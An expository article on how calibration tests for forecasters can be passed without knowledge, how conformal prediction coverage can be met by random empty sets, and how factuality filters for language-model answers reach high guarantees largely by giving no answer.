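Hart's proof shows that a good strategy exists without saying what it is. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, a set of lecture slides, gives an explicit one for a forecaster who uses only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. For rough calibration, at most half of the 25% days should be wet, and at least half of the 75% days. The forecaster keeps two running totals:

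E = wet days among the 25% days, minus half the number of 25% days

D = half the number of 75% days, minus the wet days among them.

If D is zero or less, the forecaster says 75%. Otherwise, if E is zero or less, the forecaster says 25%. If both totals are positive, the forecaster says 25% with probability D/(D + E), and 75% the rest of the time.

Suppose E is 2 and D is 6, so the forecaster says 25% with probability ¾. If it rains, there is a ¾ chance that E rises by ½ and a ¼ chance that D falls by ½. Weighted by the current totals, the expected rise of ¾ × ½ × 2 = 0.75 cancels the expected fall of ¼ × ½ × 6 = 0.75. If the day is dry, both changes reverse and cancel again. The rainmaker therefore cannot push the totals up steadily, and any excess shrinks towards zero as a share of all days.

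This is a null procedure. The forecaster uses past rain only to see which of the two forecasts is out of balance, and learns nothing about tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart point out that experts who used such a procedure would have to ignore what they knew about the weather.

Passing the calibration test is weak evidence of knowledge, but the test can still expose poor forecasters who don't try to game it. *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey of this research, quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time.

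### Harder tests

A tester could try to catch ignorant forecasters by looking for patterns they have missed. Foster and Vohra's survey considers weather that repeats the cycle dry, dry, wet, wet. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated over all days, and also over the odd-numbered or even-numbered days alone. But every day that follows two dry ones is wet, so a tester who looks only at those days will catch the forecaster. A checking rule chooses which days to look at based on what has happened before.

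*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a test that is very easy to beat. It compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster can say 100% whenever the average forecast so far is below the frequency of rain so far, and 0% whenever it is above. The two averages then converge whatever the weather does.

Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001) extended this idea of correcting accumulated errors to very large collections of checking rules. Each rule uses past outcomes to decide what to check next. A forecaster passes a rule if the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency shrinks to zero over the days the rule selects, or if the rule selects only finitely many days. Lehrer proved that if the tester draws a rule at random from a distribution the forecaster knows, the forecaster has a scheme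 that passes the drawn rule with probability one on every sequence of outcomes.

The forecaster can therefore pass any countable list of rules at once, including every rule a computer could carry out, although no computer could then carry out the forecaster's scheme. Lehrer's forecaster does not need to randomise, because these rules select days based on the past weather and not on the forecast.

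Later theorems cover tests of almost any form, not just comparisons of averages. They all assume that the forecaster knows the test and that the test is safe for experts, meaning that someone who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are, passes with probability at least 1 − ε for some small ε. The theorems differ in what the tester may look at and when the tester must give a verdict.

Alvaro Sandroni proved the first of these results in 2003. In the version given in Foster and Vohra's survey, the tester sees the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, and must pass or fail the forecaster after a fixed number of periods. For any such test, an ignorant forecaster has a randomised strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

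Olszewski and Sandroni dropped the deadline, so their tester can wait as long as she likes before rejecting a forecaster. She can also ask what the forecaster would have said if earlier days had turned out differently. But the test must be future-independent, meaning that a decision to reject depends only on the data so far and on predictions for periods up to that point. An ignorant forecaster can pass such a test on every sequence with probability 1 − ε − δ, for any δ > 0.

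*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya 2008) considers a tester who may wait for the whole infinite sequence before giving a verdict, but who sees only the predictions actually made, each about the next period. The ignorant forecaster can again pass with probability 1 − ε − δ, provided that each period has finitely many possible outcomes and the test is a Borel function. Any test a statistician is likely to write down will meet the Borel condition. Shmaya also uses the axiom of choice to prove that there is a non-Borel test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing, but this is of no practical use to a tester.

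An ignorant forecaster can pass the test because the test is designed to pass experts who know the true probabilities. Whatever method an opponent uses to choose the weather, even picking randomly among several, the weather follows some set of probabilities. A forecaster who knew those probabilities would be an expert and could pass by announcing them. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, and by extensions of von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single strategy works against all of them.

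Keeping the choice of test secret does not solve the problem if the forecaster knows the possible tests and their probabilities, because a random mixture of such tests is itself a test that is safe for experts. Limited computing power may be a bigger obstacle for an ignorant forecaster. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test, devised by Vohra and Lance Fortnow, that is quick to run but that such a forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which cryptographers have long relied on being slow. The theorems show that a passing strategy exists, but for some tests nobody could carry it out. For the ordinary calibration test, though, the strategy is as simple as keeping Pomatto's two running totals.

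### Asking for the whole theory in advance

The impossibility results do not apply if the forecaster must submit a complete theory before the first day, with a prediction for every possible history. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proved this in 2006 using an extra axiom, the continuum hypothesis. Olszewski and Sandroni proved it without that axiom in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009).

Pomatto gives a simple version. The tester uses the theory to calculate the probability that the first n days will all be wet and some later day will be dry. This probability shrinks towards zero as n grows, so she can choose an n for which it is below 1%. She rejects the theory if the first n days are all wet and a later day is dry, so a true theory has less than a 1% chance of being rejected.

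The value of n is 7 for the theory that each day has a 50% chance of rain, and 44 for the theory that each day has a 90% chance. If an ignorant forecaster picks one of these two theories at random and the weather brings 44 wet days followed by a dry one, the tester will reject whichever theory the forecaster picked. The same holds for any longer list of theories, because a run of wet days as long as the largest n leads the tester to reject them all. So there is always a sequence on which the ignorant forecaster is certain to fail.

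The tester needs the whole theory because the chance that a wet spell will end depends on what the theory predicts for every later day the spell could reach, including those it never reaches. Most real forecasters announce only tomorrow's probability, so nobody could test them this way.

The test may also reject very few ignorant forecasters. In most climates it hardly ever rains for 44 days in a row, so a forecaster who chose between those two theories would nearly always pass. Olszewski and Sandroni's full version uses infinitely many reference sequences instead of one, and an ignorant forecaster fails on all sequences except a set that is small in a topological sense. But such a set can still have a high probability. They don't claim that their test is likely to reject an ignorant forecaster, or that a passing theory is close to the truth. They also report that if the weather follows one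 of a finite list of probability laws, a forecaster who knows the list can be almost certain to pass.

The main argument given for the test is that it can deter ignorant forecasters. Suppose a forecaster receives 10 for submitting a theory and loses 20 if the test rejects it. An expert with at most a 1% chance of rejection expects to gain at least 9.8. An ignorant forecaster who considers only the worst case faces a net loss of 10 and does not submit a theory. With a manipulable test, the same forecaster could be nearly sure of a gain. However, an ignorant forecaster who expects ordinary weather will still submit a theory under either kind of test.

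Another approach is to assume something about the weather. Nabil Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues considered only processes that a forecaster can eventually learn completely from data. Their test requires the forecaster to name a date by which she will be able to predict long-run frequencies sharply. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, an expert passes this test and an uninformed forecaster cannot. But the tester has to know beforehand that the weather follows such a process. If it doesn't, the test may reject a real expert.

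### Comparing forecasters

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed cross-calibration, which tests forecasters against each other. It groups days by the combination of all the forecasters' forecasts and checks whether each forecaster is calibrated within every group. Suppose that in the town where it rains on 30% of days, A always forecasts 30%, while B forecasts 50% on some days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. A fails because its forecast is wrong for both groups, while B still passes because A's constant forecast does not divide B's groups any further.

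Feinberg and Stewart proved that an expert who knows the true probabilities passes their test with probability 1, whatever the other forecasters do. If such an expert takes part, any strategy an ignorant forecaster uses fails with probability 1 for all but a topologically small set of possible true probabilities.

This result holds only if one of the forecasters is an expert. A would pass the cross-calibration test if A were the only forecaster, or if the other one also said 30% every day. Feinberg and Stewart also have a stricter version for cases where there may be no expert. It is almost impossible for two ignorant forecasters to pass that version together, but some true experts fail it.

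Foster and Hart recommend the simpler method of comparing forecasters by their Brier scores. Anyone can push the calibration error towards zero, but to lower the rest of the score a forecaster has to separate the rainier days from the drier ones. However, Brier scores have no natural pass mark. A score of 0.17 is good in this town, where always forecasting the base rate gives 0.21. If rain depended on the toss of a fair coin, no forecaster could expect to do better than 0.25. Foster and Vohra's survey therefore recommends such scores for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one alone.

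Foster and Hart also asked whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise. Their method, calibeating, replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. C's 60% forecasts become about 50%, because about half of the earlier days with that forecast were wet, and its 20% forecasts become about 10%. C's Brier score falls from 0.18 towards B's 0.17, and the difference between the two scores is C's calibration error.

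They proved that the method achieves this in the long run for any weather and any sequence of forecasts, even though it uses only information available at the time. The new forecasts may not be calibrated, but a more complicated, randomised version of the method ensures that they are. But neither version can create expertise. The method announces about 30% every day when applied to A.

### Contracts instead of tests

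A buyer of forecasts may care more about whether ignorant forecasters will offer their services than about reaching a verdict on them. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) looked for contracts that every expert would accept and at least some charlatans would refuse. They showed that no such contract exists if an expert is simply someone who starts with better beliefs, so they defined an expert as someone who can find things out.

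In their example, one theory gives the first of two outcomes a 75% chance and the other gives it 25%. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times out of four. Suppose the buyer pays the forecaster 36, asks which outcome is less likely, and charges 80 if that outcome occurs. A charlatan who thinks the two outcomes equally likely expects to lose 4, because there is a 50% chance of paying the penalty. An expert with the same belief can run the study, which reduces that chance to 37.5%. If the study costs 5, the expert expects to gain 1.

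With these numbers, a charlatan refuses only if he puts the chance of the first outcome between 45% and 55%. One who puts it at 40%, for no good reason, expects to gain 4, so he signs. Whitmeyer and Zhang proved that no contract acceptable to all experts can deter every charlatan, because a charlatan might hold any belief that an expert might hold, before or after learning. The buyer must also know roughly how much a study costs and how much it helps, since a single payment and penalty must suit every expert.

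## Prediction sets that keep their coverage by being empty at random

Weather forecasters give a probability of rain, but many machine-learning models give only a single best guess. Conformal prediction, which the courier firm used in a simple form, turns that guess into a set of possible answers.

### From a score to a set

The most common form is split conformal prediction, which divides past cases into two parts. Suppose a hospital has the records of 198 patients and wants to give a range for the number of days a new patient will stay. It takes these steps:

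1. Train a model on 99 of the records. Any kind of model will do.
2. Choose a score that measures how badly a possible answer fits the model's prediction. For numbers, this is usually the distance between the two.
3. Calculate the score of the actual stay for each of the other 99 patients, who form the calibration set.
4. Sort these 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n calibration cases and a permitted error of α, the rank to take is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
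5. For the new patient, report every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the model predicts 6 days and the threshold is 3, the range is 3 to 9 days.

If the new patient and the 99 calibration patients are exchangeable, and no two scores are equal, the same argument about ranks applies as for the courier firm. The new patient's score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100, in which case the range contains the actual stay.

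Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage holds for any model and any score, although they call the choice of score the most important decision a user makes. The hospital could even ignore the patient and score each possible stay from 1 to 30 days with a random number between 0 and 1. The threshold would be about 0.9, so every length of stay, including the true one, would have a 90% chance of being in the set. The set would contain 27 of the 30 possible stays on average.

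Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, included a null procedure of this kind in a real comparison. They predicted how 4,591 Americans had answered a question about the impact of AI, with five options from "very positive" to "very negative". A baseline that used only how common each answer was reached 91.0% coverage, with an average of 3.74 options per set. Their best model used 66 other facts about each person, which reduced the average to 3.24 options but did not improve coverage (90.5%).

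The usual score for numerical predictions also depends only on the central prediction, as Cotton (2026) points out in *Marginally Useful*. Two forecasters who make the same central prediction therefore get identical ranges, even if one understands the uncertainty far better. Cotton quotes Benjamin Recht's remark that conformal validity "almost invites you to use garbage prediction functions".

For these reasons, researchers usually compare conformal methods by average set size as well as coverage, much as Neyman asked for statistical power in hypothesis tests.

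### The Prejudicial Trick

*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method can do better on coverage and length while becoming less useful. In its example, two doctors, Alice and Bob, estimate how long patients will take to recover. In past records, 60% of patients recovered within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice gives every patient a range of 0 to 4 years. Bob gives three in four patients, chosen at random, a range of 0 to 5 years and tells the rest "0 years".

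Alice's range is right for 60% of patients. Bob gives three-quarters of his patients the longer range, which is right for 80% of them, so he is also right for 0.75 × 80% = 60% overall. Alice's ranges average 4 years and Bob's average 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years, so Bob does better on average length. But he tells a quarter of his patients that they will recover at once, and a patient who asks twice may get two different answers.

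Min and colleagues call the general method the Prejudicial Trick. It starts from any conformal method with permitted error α, and a probability p between 1 − α and 1. For each new case, it does one of two things:

- with probability 1 − p, it returns an empty set or a single point
- with probability p, it runs the original method with a smaller permitted error, α′ = 1 − (1 − α)/p.

The empty sets never contain the true answer, and the others contain it with probability 1 − α′. Overall coverage is therefore

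p × (1 − α′) = p × (1 − α)/p = 1 − α.

For Bob, α is 0.4, p is 0.75 and α′ is 0.2. With a 90% target and p = 0.95, 5% of the sets are empty and the non-empty sets have 94.7% coverage. As p falls towards 1 − α, the non-empty sets grow. When p reaches 1 − α, they include everything, which gives Lumley's die interval.

### When the trick shortens the average

Let L(c) be the average length of the original method's ranges at coverage c. The trick's average length is p × L(c/p), because a share p of its ranges must reach the higher coverage c/p. If u stands for that higher coverage, the trick shortens the average when

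L(u)/u < L(c)/c,

which means that the longer ranges need less length per point of coverage. Alice's range uses 4/60 = 0.067 years per percentage point, and Bob's longer one uses 5/80 = 0.0625.

A good model often does not meet this condition. If its errors follow a normal distribution around zero, a 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide. With p = 0.95, the non-empty ranges have to be 3.88 standard deviations wide, and the average width is 3.68. Min and colleagues proved that with such errors the trick increases the average width for every choice of α and p.

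The trick works better on models that are systematically wrong. In a synthetic experiment, Min and colleagues generated outcomes from a linear function of two inputs, plus noise that was close to +20 or −20 with equal probability. They fitted an ordinary linear model, which predicts the middle, where outcomes almost never fall. A range around that prediction includes almost no outcomes until it extends nearly 20 units in each direction, but a few more units are then enough to include almost all of them. Raising coverage therefore adds little to the length of a range, while replacing a range with an empty set removes its whole length.

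| Target coverage | p | Ordinary method: coverage | Ordinary method: length | With the trick: coverage | With the trick: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.96 | 90.6% | 22.89 | 90.9% | 22.61 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 90.6% | 22.89 | 90.4% | 22.71 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 79.2% | 21.89 | 79.9% | 21.26 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 79.2% | 21.89 | 79.6% | 21.59 |

These are averages over five runs. The lengths look like half-widths, since a range that reaches both clusters must be about 40 units long. The largest reduction is 2.9%, at the 80% level. The reductions at the 90% level could be due to chance, given the reported standard errors.

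Min and colleagues also tried the trick on ten public datasets, with a 90% target and p = 0.95, after adding a constant error to each model to imitate a badly specified one. Average length fell on nine of the datasets, for example from 20.46 to 19.59 on bicycle-rental data, and coverage stayed at about 90%. The error added to the bicycle model was 10 units and accounted for nearly all of the length. An analyst who plotted the errors would have noticed and subtracted it. The experiments show that a worse method can score better on the usual measures, but not that the trick would shorten the ranges of a carefully built model.

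Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, gives the general reason why mixing can help. If methods may choose at random between different sets, the graph of the smallest possible average set size against the permitted error is convex, so a straight line joining two points on it never passes below it. Without random choice, the graph can rise above such a line, and mixing the methods at the line's two ends brings the average size down to the line. Liu's analysis allows mixtures that include the empty set and the set of all answers.

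### Stronger guarantees that the trick also meets

Requiring conditional coverage would not rule out Bob's method. Suppose his longer range is right for 80% of patients of every age and medical history. His random choice doesn't depend on the patient, so his coverage is 0.75 × 80% = 60% for every kind of patient too. Min and colleagues proved that if the original method has conditional coverage at every level, the randomized version does too.

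The trick can also make coverage look fairer. In the same experiments, Min and colleagues measured coverage in 15 groups, and it rose in 12. In the group with the lowest coverage, part of a survey of medical spending, it rose from 75.5% to 81.8%. The empty sets reduce every group's coverage by the same proportion, while the wider ranges raise it most in groups that the original ranges often missed.

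*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* had already pointed out that even the extreme case, which works like Lumley's die, has exact conditional coverage for any data.

Liu studies a guarantee that, whatever the data, the share of sets that have actually missed is no more than, say, 10% after every prediction. The first nine sets must then include every possible answer, because a single miss among them would push the share above 10%. A null procedure can also meet this guarantee by repeating a cycle of nine sets that include every possible answer, followed by one empty set.

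### Running the method again

Min and colleagues proposed a measure called interval stability to detect the trick. The checker runs a method many times on the same case with the same calibration data, calculates the variance of the set's size, and averages that variance over cases. Higher values mean less stable sets. Alice scores 0 because her range never changes, and Bob scores 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² = 4.7. On all ten datasets, ordinary split conformal prediction scored 0 and the trick scored above 0.

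Min and colleagues intended the measure to supplement coverage and length, and they acknowledge that every deterministic method scores 0. Bob can therefore score 0 by saying "0 years" to patients whose record number ends in 00 to 24 and "0 to 5 years" to everybody else, because each patient then gets the same answer every time. If the last two digits are unrelated to recovery, his coverage and average length are the same as before.

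A similar problem could arise by accident in localized conformal prediction, which adjusts each range to the case's estimated difficulty. Min and colleagues showed that their trick is a special case of this method, with an estimator that arbitrarily gives almost zero for some cases and 1 for the rest. A researcher who retrains the estimator several times and reports the run with the shortest ranges is cherry-picking, even though the chosen predictor gives the same range for a given case every time.

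The measure also depends only on size, so a method that returned "0 to 4 years" or "10 to 14 years" at random would count as perfectly stable.

A better check for numerical predictions is the interval score, which *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses to assess coverage and width together. Lower scores are better. If the range contains the outcome, the score is the range's length. If not, the score is the length plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the range missed.

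With α = 0.4, the penalty is 5 for each year by which a range misses. For a patient who recovers after 3 years, Alice scores 4. Bob scores 5 if he gives the longer range and 15 if he says "0 years", which is 7.5 on average. Bob's expected score is worse than Alice's for every patient who takes more than about ten weeks to recover. Choosing a range at random never improves the expected score, because a fixed range with the same average endpoints does at least as well. The score depends on a distance between answers, so it doesn't work for sets of labels such as diagnoses.

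An auditor could also catch the version that uses record numbers by checking coverage for records whose numbers end in 00 to 24, where it is zero. But few auditors would think to check that group, and nobody can check every possible group.

### Groups that the average hides

Coverage can also fail for a group without any trick, as it did for the doctor's patients under 25. In a comment on Jessica Hullman's blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, Angelopoulos warned that a conformal method can make all its errors on one class and still have the right average coverage.

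Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured coverage within each class for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that match images to written labels. They set the thresholds for 90% coverage on half of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 classes of object, and then tested the models on drawings of the same classes. Coverage was about 86% overall, but below 70% in 10–12% of the classes and zero in the worst ones. With 50 drawings per class, a method with 90% coverage in every class would almost never fall below 70% in any of them by chance.

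The conformal guarantee does not apply to the drawings, because they are not exchangeable with the photographs, and their 86% coverage is below the target. The other half of the photographs is a clearer example because the guarantee does apply to them, yet coverage in the worst class was only about 20%.

Overall coverage on the drawings stays high because the models are usually right. When a model's first choice was correct, its set contained the true class 97–99% of the time, compared with 65–75% when it was wrong. Classes that the models often get wrong therefore have low coverage. Sharma and Dutta could not identify these classes in advance from the models' accuracy or confidence on photographs. Raising the target to 99.9% increased CLIP's coverage in its worst class to only 31%, while its average set grew to 453 of the 1,000 classes.

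When some cases are harder to predict than others, a single threshold makes the ranges too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. Suppose half of a courier firm's parcels go to addresses in town, where its delivery-time forecasts are wrong by up to 10 minutes, and half go to the country, where they are wrong by up to 100 minutes. Within each limit, all error sizes are equally likely. The 90% threshold for all parcels together is 80 minutes, which covers every parcel in town but only 80% of those in the country. The ranges for town customers are also eight times as wide as they need to be.

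Cotton calculates how much accuracy a forecaster loses by turning errors pooled in this way into a full probability forecast. The loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, equals the information the inputs carry about the errors. No recalibration that ignores the inputs can reduce it. Cotton also expresses the loss as a gambler's profit. In the courier example, somebody who knew each parcel's destination and bet against odds based on the pooled errors could multiply their money by about 1.7 per parcel in the long run.

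### Why there is no useful guarantee for each individual

Ideally, the coverage would hold for each patient, given everything the doctor knows about them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* explains why no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Measurements such as blood pressure vary continuously, so the records almost never contain a patient exactly like the new one. Unless we assume that similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, the records don't limit what could happen to the new patient, so the range must allow for any outcome. Earlier work by Vovk, and by Lei and Wasserman, had shown that any method with this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient.

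The paper then considers a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Ranges with 99.5% coverage overall meet it, because even if all the misses fell within one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of its members. These ranges can be far wider than ordinary 95% ones, but the main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better.

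Under the theorem, a method can reduce the average length only by returning some empty sets at random. For example, it could use ranges with 99.75% coverage and replace 2.6% of them with empty sets. Depending on the data, this may make the average length shorter. So a method very like Bob's may be the most efficient way to meet a requirement that was supposed to protect individual patients.

### Partial remedies

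Useful guarantees are possible again if the statistician names the groups in advance and the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. The paper's method finds a threshold for each named group and uses the largest one that applies to the new patient. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) shows that quantile regression on held-out data, a standard technique, gives the best possible worst-case guarantees for groups.

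If the groups don't overlap, the simplest remedy is to calibrate each one separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The courier firm would then use thresholds of 9 minutes in town and 90 in the country. Coverage would be 90% in both places, and the average threshold would fall from 80 minutes to 49.5.

*Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) reports success with this approach on five datasets. It sets a 90% coverage target and divides cases into quarters by predicted value. A single threshold gave 77.8% coverage in the worst quarter of one dataset. Separate thresholds kept coverage in the quarter with the highest predicted values within 3 percentage points of the target on all five datasets.

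Rafe and Das had a worse result in their survey, which they divided into twelve groups by race and education. The average gap in coverage between the best and worst groups was 13.5 points with one threshold and 14.7 with a separate threshold for each group. They attribute this to the small groups, one of which had only 32 calibration cases. But much of the gap is probably noise, because the small groups also had few people in each test. Averaged over 100 random divisions of the data, coverage with one threshold ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3% across the groups. Separate thresholds raised coverage for the lowest group, Black college graduates, from 86.7% to 92.5%, but made the sets larger.

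With very few cases, separate calibration can meet its guarantee without giving any information. For a 90% target and five calibration cases, the threshold should be the score at rank 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, rounded up to 6, but there are only five scores. The method then sets the threshold to infinity and returns every possible answer. Sharma and Dutta found this when they had five or fewer labelled drawings per class. With 15 per class, coverage in the worst class was about 53%. If a class has no calibration cases, its members are not exchangeable with the calibration data, and *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) points out that no guarantee of this kind can extend to it.

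Other methods provide a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) controls the average coverage over classes, counting rare and common classes equally. This prevents a method from leaving all the rare classes uncovered, but an average of 90% over 1,000 classes still allows zero coverage in 100 of them. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) tested a localized method on five datasets, each divided into ten parts by how common similar cases were. Coverage improved in the worst part of every dataset, though the prediction ranges were usually longer.

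*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) adjusts the threshold using the model's confidence and a "trust score", which compares a case's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from examples of other classes. In tests on clinical photographs, this improved coverage across skin types even though the method had no information about skin type. The method can help with groups that nobody has labelled if the model's overconfidence causes the misses.

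Sharma and Dutta also tried using a set only if it contained five classes or fewer, and otherwise giving no answer. CLIP then answered for 47% of the drawings, with 88% coverage and an average of 2.3 classes per set. This rule avoids many of the difficult drawings without making the model better at them. The 88% is only a measurement, because the conformal guarantee does not extend to cases selected by the size of their sets.

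## Guarantees on language-model answers that are met by giving no answer

Conformal prediction is useful when people can act on a set of possible answers, such as a range for the length of a hospital stay. But a user who asks a language model for a short biography does not want a collection of possible biographies. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, attach a conformal guarantee to a single text. Their filter deletes the least certain claims from the model's answer and guarantees, with a probability of, say, 90%, that the rest contains no false claim. If the filter deletes every claim, the empty answer counts as a success because it contains nothing false.

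### Deleting claims until the rest is correct

For a 90% guarantee, the method takes these steps:

1. The language model answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a number that should be higher for true claims. For example, the model answers the same question five more times, and the score is the number of new answers that contain the claim.
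3. People check the claims in the answers to a set of calibration questions, and record the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each answer.
4. The threshold is the recorded score at the same rank as in the hospital example. With 19 calibration questions, it is the 18th smallest.
5. For a new question, the filter deletes every claim that scores no higher than the threshold and merges the others into a text.

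The proof uses the same rank argument as the hospital proof. If the questions are exchangeable, the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. If it is, the filter deletes it and every other false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto also proved that, when no two recorded scores are equal, the success rate exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions. So if the filter also deletes many true claims, the cause is usually that the score doesn't separate true claims from false ones well, rather than that the proof is loose.

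Under this guarantee, an answer counts as correct if the full truth implies it. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "in Kentucky" is a correct answer to the question of where he was born. Each answer therefore corresponds to a conformal set, made up of all the statements that would imply it, and the set grows as the answer becomes vaguer. Every statement implies an empty answer, so the set for an empty answer contains every possible statement, just as the whole real line in Lumley's die procedure contains every possible value.

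The proof needs this convention because some answers may contain a false claim with a very high score, and the filter can guarantee a safe result for them only by deleting everything. Mohri and Hashimoto warned that the threshold might be so high that the outputs are "uninformative or even empty".

As with the hospital's ranges, the guarantee holds for any score, and the experiments included random scores as a baseline. Suppose every answer has ten claims, one of them false, and each claim gets a random score between 0 and 1. The threshold will be about 0.9, which gives every claim, true or false, a 90% chance of deletion. The filter will keep one claim in ten on average, and about 35% of the answers will be empty. A score that perfectly separated true claims from false ones would delete only the false claim and keep the other nine, with the same 90% guarantee.

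In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the filter kept much of the content of GPT-4's answers. They checked the answers by hand for 50 items from each of three collections. Only about 25% of the short biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims overall. Most biographies lost about half of their content, rather than a few losing all of it. The entry on the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. On mathematics problems, the filter raised the share of error-free solutions by about 15 percentage points and removed only about 10% of the steps.

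### How much of the success is silence

Later studies set stricter targets. To see what happened, let c be the answer rate, meaning the share of questions for which at least one claim is left, and let q be the share of those answers in which every remaining claim is correct. All the empty answers count as successes, so

overall success = (1 − c) + c × q.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, use this formula to interpret their tests of two models, one of which was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each model searches Wikipedia for evidence, can search up to two more times, and then writes an answer, which goes to the filter. The test questions included Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries.

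With a 95% target, GPT-6 Luna's answer rate was 17.23%, and 89.14% of the answers it gave had support for every claim. The formula gives

overall success = 0.8277 + 0.1723 × 0.8914 = 0.8277 + 0.1536 = 0.981.

The overall success rate is therefore about 98%, of which 83 percentage points come from giving no answer and 15 from answering. The table applies the same calculation to every target Rehman and Yeh tried.

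| Target | No answer | Every claim supported | At least one unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 653 | 347 |
| 80% | 207 | 619 | 174 |
| 85% | 370 | 518 | 112 |
| 90% | 486 | 434 | 79 |
| 92.5% | 642 | 308 | 50 |
| 95% | 828 | 154 | 19 |

*GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, per 1,000 questions, rounded.*

The mildest filter halves the number of answers with an unsupported claim and removes few good answers. Raising the target from 90% to 95% removes 60 more bad answers and 280 more good ones. The success rate rises throughout the table, so a user who reads only that figure would see steady improvement and miss the loss of good answers.

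These figures are rough because each collection had only 60 questions and GPT-6 Luna judged whether the evidence supported its own claims. Rehman and Yeh divided each collection 100 times into 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing. The formula is only approximate for averages over many divisions, and can overstate the overall rate by up to about one percentage point.

The model gives no answer so often partly because the calibration sets are small. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the threshold's rank among the calibration scores is 0.95 × 31 = 29.45, rounded up to 30. The threshold is therefore the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim in all 30 answers, so a single unsupported claim with a high score can leave the model with no answer to most other questions.

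The filter is still better than a null procedure that keeps or deletes whole answers at random. GPT-6 Luna's unfiltered answers contained an unsupported claim 34.7% of the time. A random procedure could therefore give 14% of them unchanged (5% divided by 34.7%), give no answer otherwise, and meet the 95% target exactly. The real filter answered only slightly more often, at 17%, but 89% of its answers were fully supported, compared with 65% for the random procedure. The useful comparison is therefore between q and the model's success rate without a filter, because withholding answers at random does not change that rate.

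In an earlier study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), the filter sometimes did little more than withhold answers. The study used a fixed search procedure instead of letting the model decide when to stop. The table shows its results for an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, on Natural Questions.

| Target | Answer rate | Answers with every claim supported |
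|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| 85% | 46.4% | 74.3% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| 92.5% | 20.6% | 73.5% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

When the target rose from 85% to 95%, the model stopped answering more than a third of the questions, and the answers it still gave were no more reliable. Overall success at the 95% target was still 96.4%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents, overall success was 97.2%, though the model answered only 10.8% of the questions and 78% of those answers were fully supported. At these rates, each test half contains only about three answers, so the last row is imprecise, but the pattern begins well before that row.

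The same model, score and target gave a much better result on trivia questions, where the model answered 48% of the questions and 95% of its answers had full support. The guarantee was the same for all three collections, so nobody could have predicted this difference from it.

A guarantee that the overall failure rate is at most α allows a failure rate of up to α/c among the answers given, where c is the answer rate. For GPT-6 Luna, that is 5% divided by 17.23%, or 29%. If the answer rate falls to 5% or below, every answer could contain a false claim and the guarantee would still hold.

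### Measures that do not reward silence

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, proposed reporting c and q separately, calling c the non-empty rate and q the non-vacuous empirical factuality. Their experiments gave the model a reference text that was enough to answer the question, so an empty answer was a system failure, not a sensible refusal. They found that filters often produced empty or useless answers when the factuality target was high.

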